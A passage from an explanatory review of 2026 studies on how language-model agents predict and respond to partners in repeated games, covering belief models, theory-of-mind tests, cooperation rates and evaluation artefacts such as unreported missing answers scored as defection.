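By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an early reasoning model, played almost perfectly against the fixed rock-paper-scissors opponents while predicting only 64 percent of their moves. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89 percent of moves but lost 4.8 points a round. One possible reason is that a model can predict tit-for-tat's next move without recognizing that tit-for-tat would return cooperation, something the smaller DeepSeek model described earlier also often missed.

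*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a similar gap in three newer open models. The researchers trained simple statistical tools to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how likely its opponent was to make each move. In about 95 percent of repeated two-move games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. When they wrote the estimate into the prompt, the model's choices changed considerably, but its payoffs did not reliably improve. One cause was a preference for whichever move was labeled "A".

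The gap is smaller in stronger models. Sobotka and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

Jobs usually offer far more options than laboratory games. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models household tasks in which each agent had private information and could send only limited messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents had completed when each had all the information. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, yet the models correctly answered an average of 45 percent of questions about what their partners knew.

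These figures exaggerate the gap because the task score requires three successes in a row and the question score doesn't. Averaged over single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 7 percent of the hard tasks and answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers also modelled the hard tasks mainly on ones that earlier models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro completed 39 percent of the tasks and answered only 28 percent of the questions correctly. An agent can evidently do the right thing without being able to state its partner's belief, and can also state the belief but fail to act on it.

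Researchers therefore need to check whether an agent uses its belief model. One way is to replace the written belief with its opposite just before the agent acts. If the agent behaves the same way, the content of the belief can't explain any difference from the baseline agent.

### Do the beliefs fit together?

People can usually predict an action from what someone wants and believes, and infer wants and beliefs from an action. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a May 2024 version of GPT-4o could do both. In one puzzle, a man stands beside a closed box, with a basket 50 steps away. GPT-4o read which fruit he liked and what he thought each container held, then predicted which container he would open. Over 243 combinations, its answers were closest to those of a model that weighs beliefs, desires and effort together.

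Muchovej and colleagues then turned the puzzle into a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation between versions was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. Even within one version, the mental states it inferred from an action did not always lead it to predict that action.

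The comparison between the two versions is strict, because a consistent reasoner could give different answers. Waiting an extra 85 minutes may be much worse than walking 50 steps. The inconsistency within a single version is harder to excuse. It means that a belief model might record that Ben wants to finish early and then predict that he will volunteer for extra work. An agent that ignored one of these statements could be acting sensibly. A developer could avoid such conflicts by requiring each prediction to follow from the recorded beliefs.

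A belief model also has to be updated as events happen. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024, in a ten-round public goods game. Teo first told the models the other players' average contribution and asked for a response. The largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more tokens for each one-token increase in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

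During actual play, however, the models' contributions rose slightly on average, while those of people in an earlier experiment fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but almost never cut its contribution in a known final round. Teo concludes that the models choose a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and then keep to it.

The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because each agent played with copies of itself. If everyone gives about the same amount, nobody has a reason to revise their beliefs. Human contributions can fall because conditional cooperators discover that others are free-riding. Last-round behaviour is better evidence, though Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger models defected at the end.

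If Teo is right, a belief model could help by updating the agent's estimate of its partners after every round, since the largest model responded sensibly when given one. But updating could also reduce cooperation, because an agent that notices free-riding would contribute less.

### When a failure to answer looks like defection

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their earlier results against the raw transcripts of 1,855 games. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models reached that limit before giving an answer, and the software filled in a move (defection, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma) without reporting an error.

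Kimi K2 gave no answer in 78 percent of its prisoner's dilemma rounds. The first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing", a claim the researchers have since withdrawn. Across all the models, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent when only real answers were counted, although the recorded rate fell to 76 percent. The researchers also withdrew a claim that bluffing in another game approached the theoretical optimum of 34 percent, because the optimum under the rules the models played was 67 percent.

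The same fault could make a belief model look harmful. An agent that writes down its beliefs uses more tokens than the baseline agent and is more likely to reach its token limit before it chooses a move. If the software records missing answers as defection, cooperation will appear to fall even when the beliefs have no effect on the agent's choices.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Even when every answer is real, cooperation may not show that an agent understands the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a ten-round collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and must put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p.

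A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). Contributing therefore benefits the group only when p is above one-half.

The table shows average contributions when six copies of a model played together. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own payoff mattered.

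| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no danger. Neutral wording alone changed little, but stating the selfish goal sharply reduced these needless contributions in three of the four. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10 percent risk and a fair share at 90 percent.

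Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain this. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified correctly whether contributing or keeping the money paid more, but under the original prompt they contributed about the same either way. Extreme caution might explain paying to avoid even a small risk, but not paying when there is no risk.

The models did respond to their partners, despite the paper's title. When the models played with programs that always gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for four of the five. But when the best reply was to contribute nothing throughout, no model did so. With partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each wasted more than 11 units after the target was out of reach.

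If a belief model helped such an agent see that its contribution was useless, cooperation would fall, but the agent would be making a better decision. Counting only contributions would make this look like harm, so a test should also measure how well the group does.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People in a laboratory have often never seen the game before, while a language model may have read many discussions of it. A model that remembers the standard answer will seem to reason more deeply in the game than it would in an unfamiliar job. The effect on cooperation depends on which answer it remembers. The textbook answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but many stories about climate change favour contributing.

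The wording of a game can greatly affect how an LLM plays it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under their original description of a game and at least 65 percent of the time under two drier descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under all three. The drier versions also displayed the permitted moves differently, so familiarity may not be the cause of GPT-4o-mini's change.

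Training a model to be helpful probably makes it look more cooperative than a person would be in the same game. In Teo's experiment, models trained to follow instructions made higher opening contributions than the versions without that training. Games may therefore underestimate exploitation in a workplace where each agent has a selfish target, as the effect of stating a selfish goal suggests. Helpfulness can also distort a test of belief models in either direction. If the baseline agent already cooperates almost every time, a belief model has little room to increase cooperation and much more room to reduce it. But an agent that has learned to be generous may recognise that it could exploit a partner and choose not to, which would hide a risk that appears under a different prompt.

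Finally, many experiments pair a model with copies of itself. An agent can predict a copy well by assuming that the copy thinks as it does, though this assumption is often wrong among people. Tests with copies may therefore underestimate how much a belief model would help in a mixed team.

Using copies of one model can also make cooperation look more robust than it is. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target in the collective-risk game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one agent with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Using copies has the opposite effect when agents have to do different things. In Mu and colleagues' A-or-B game, for example, identical agents kept matching each other's choices.
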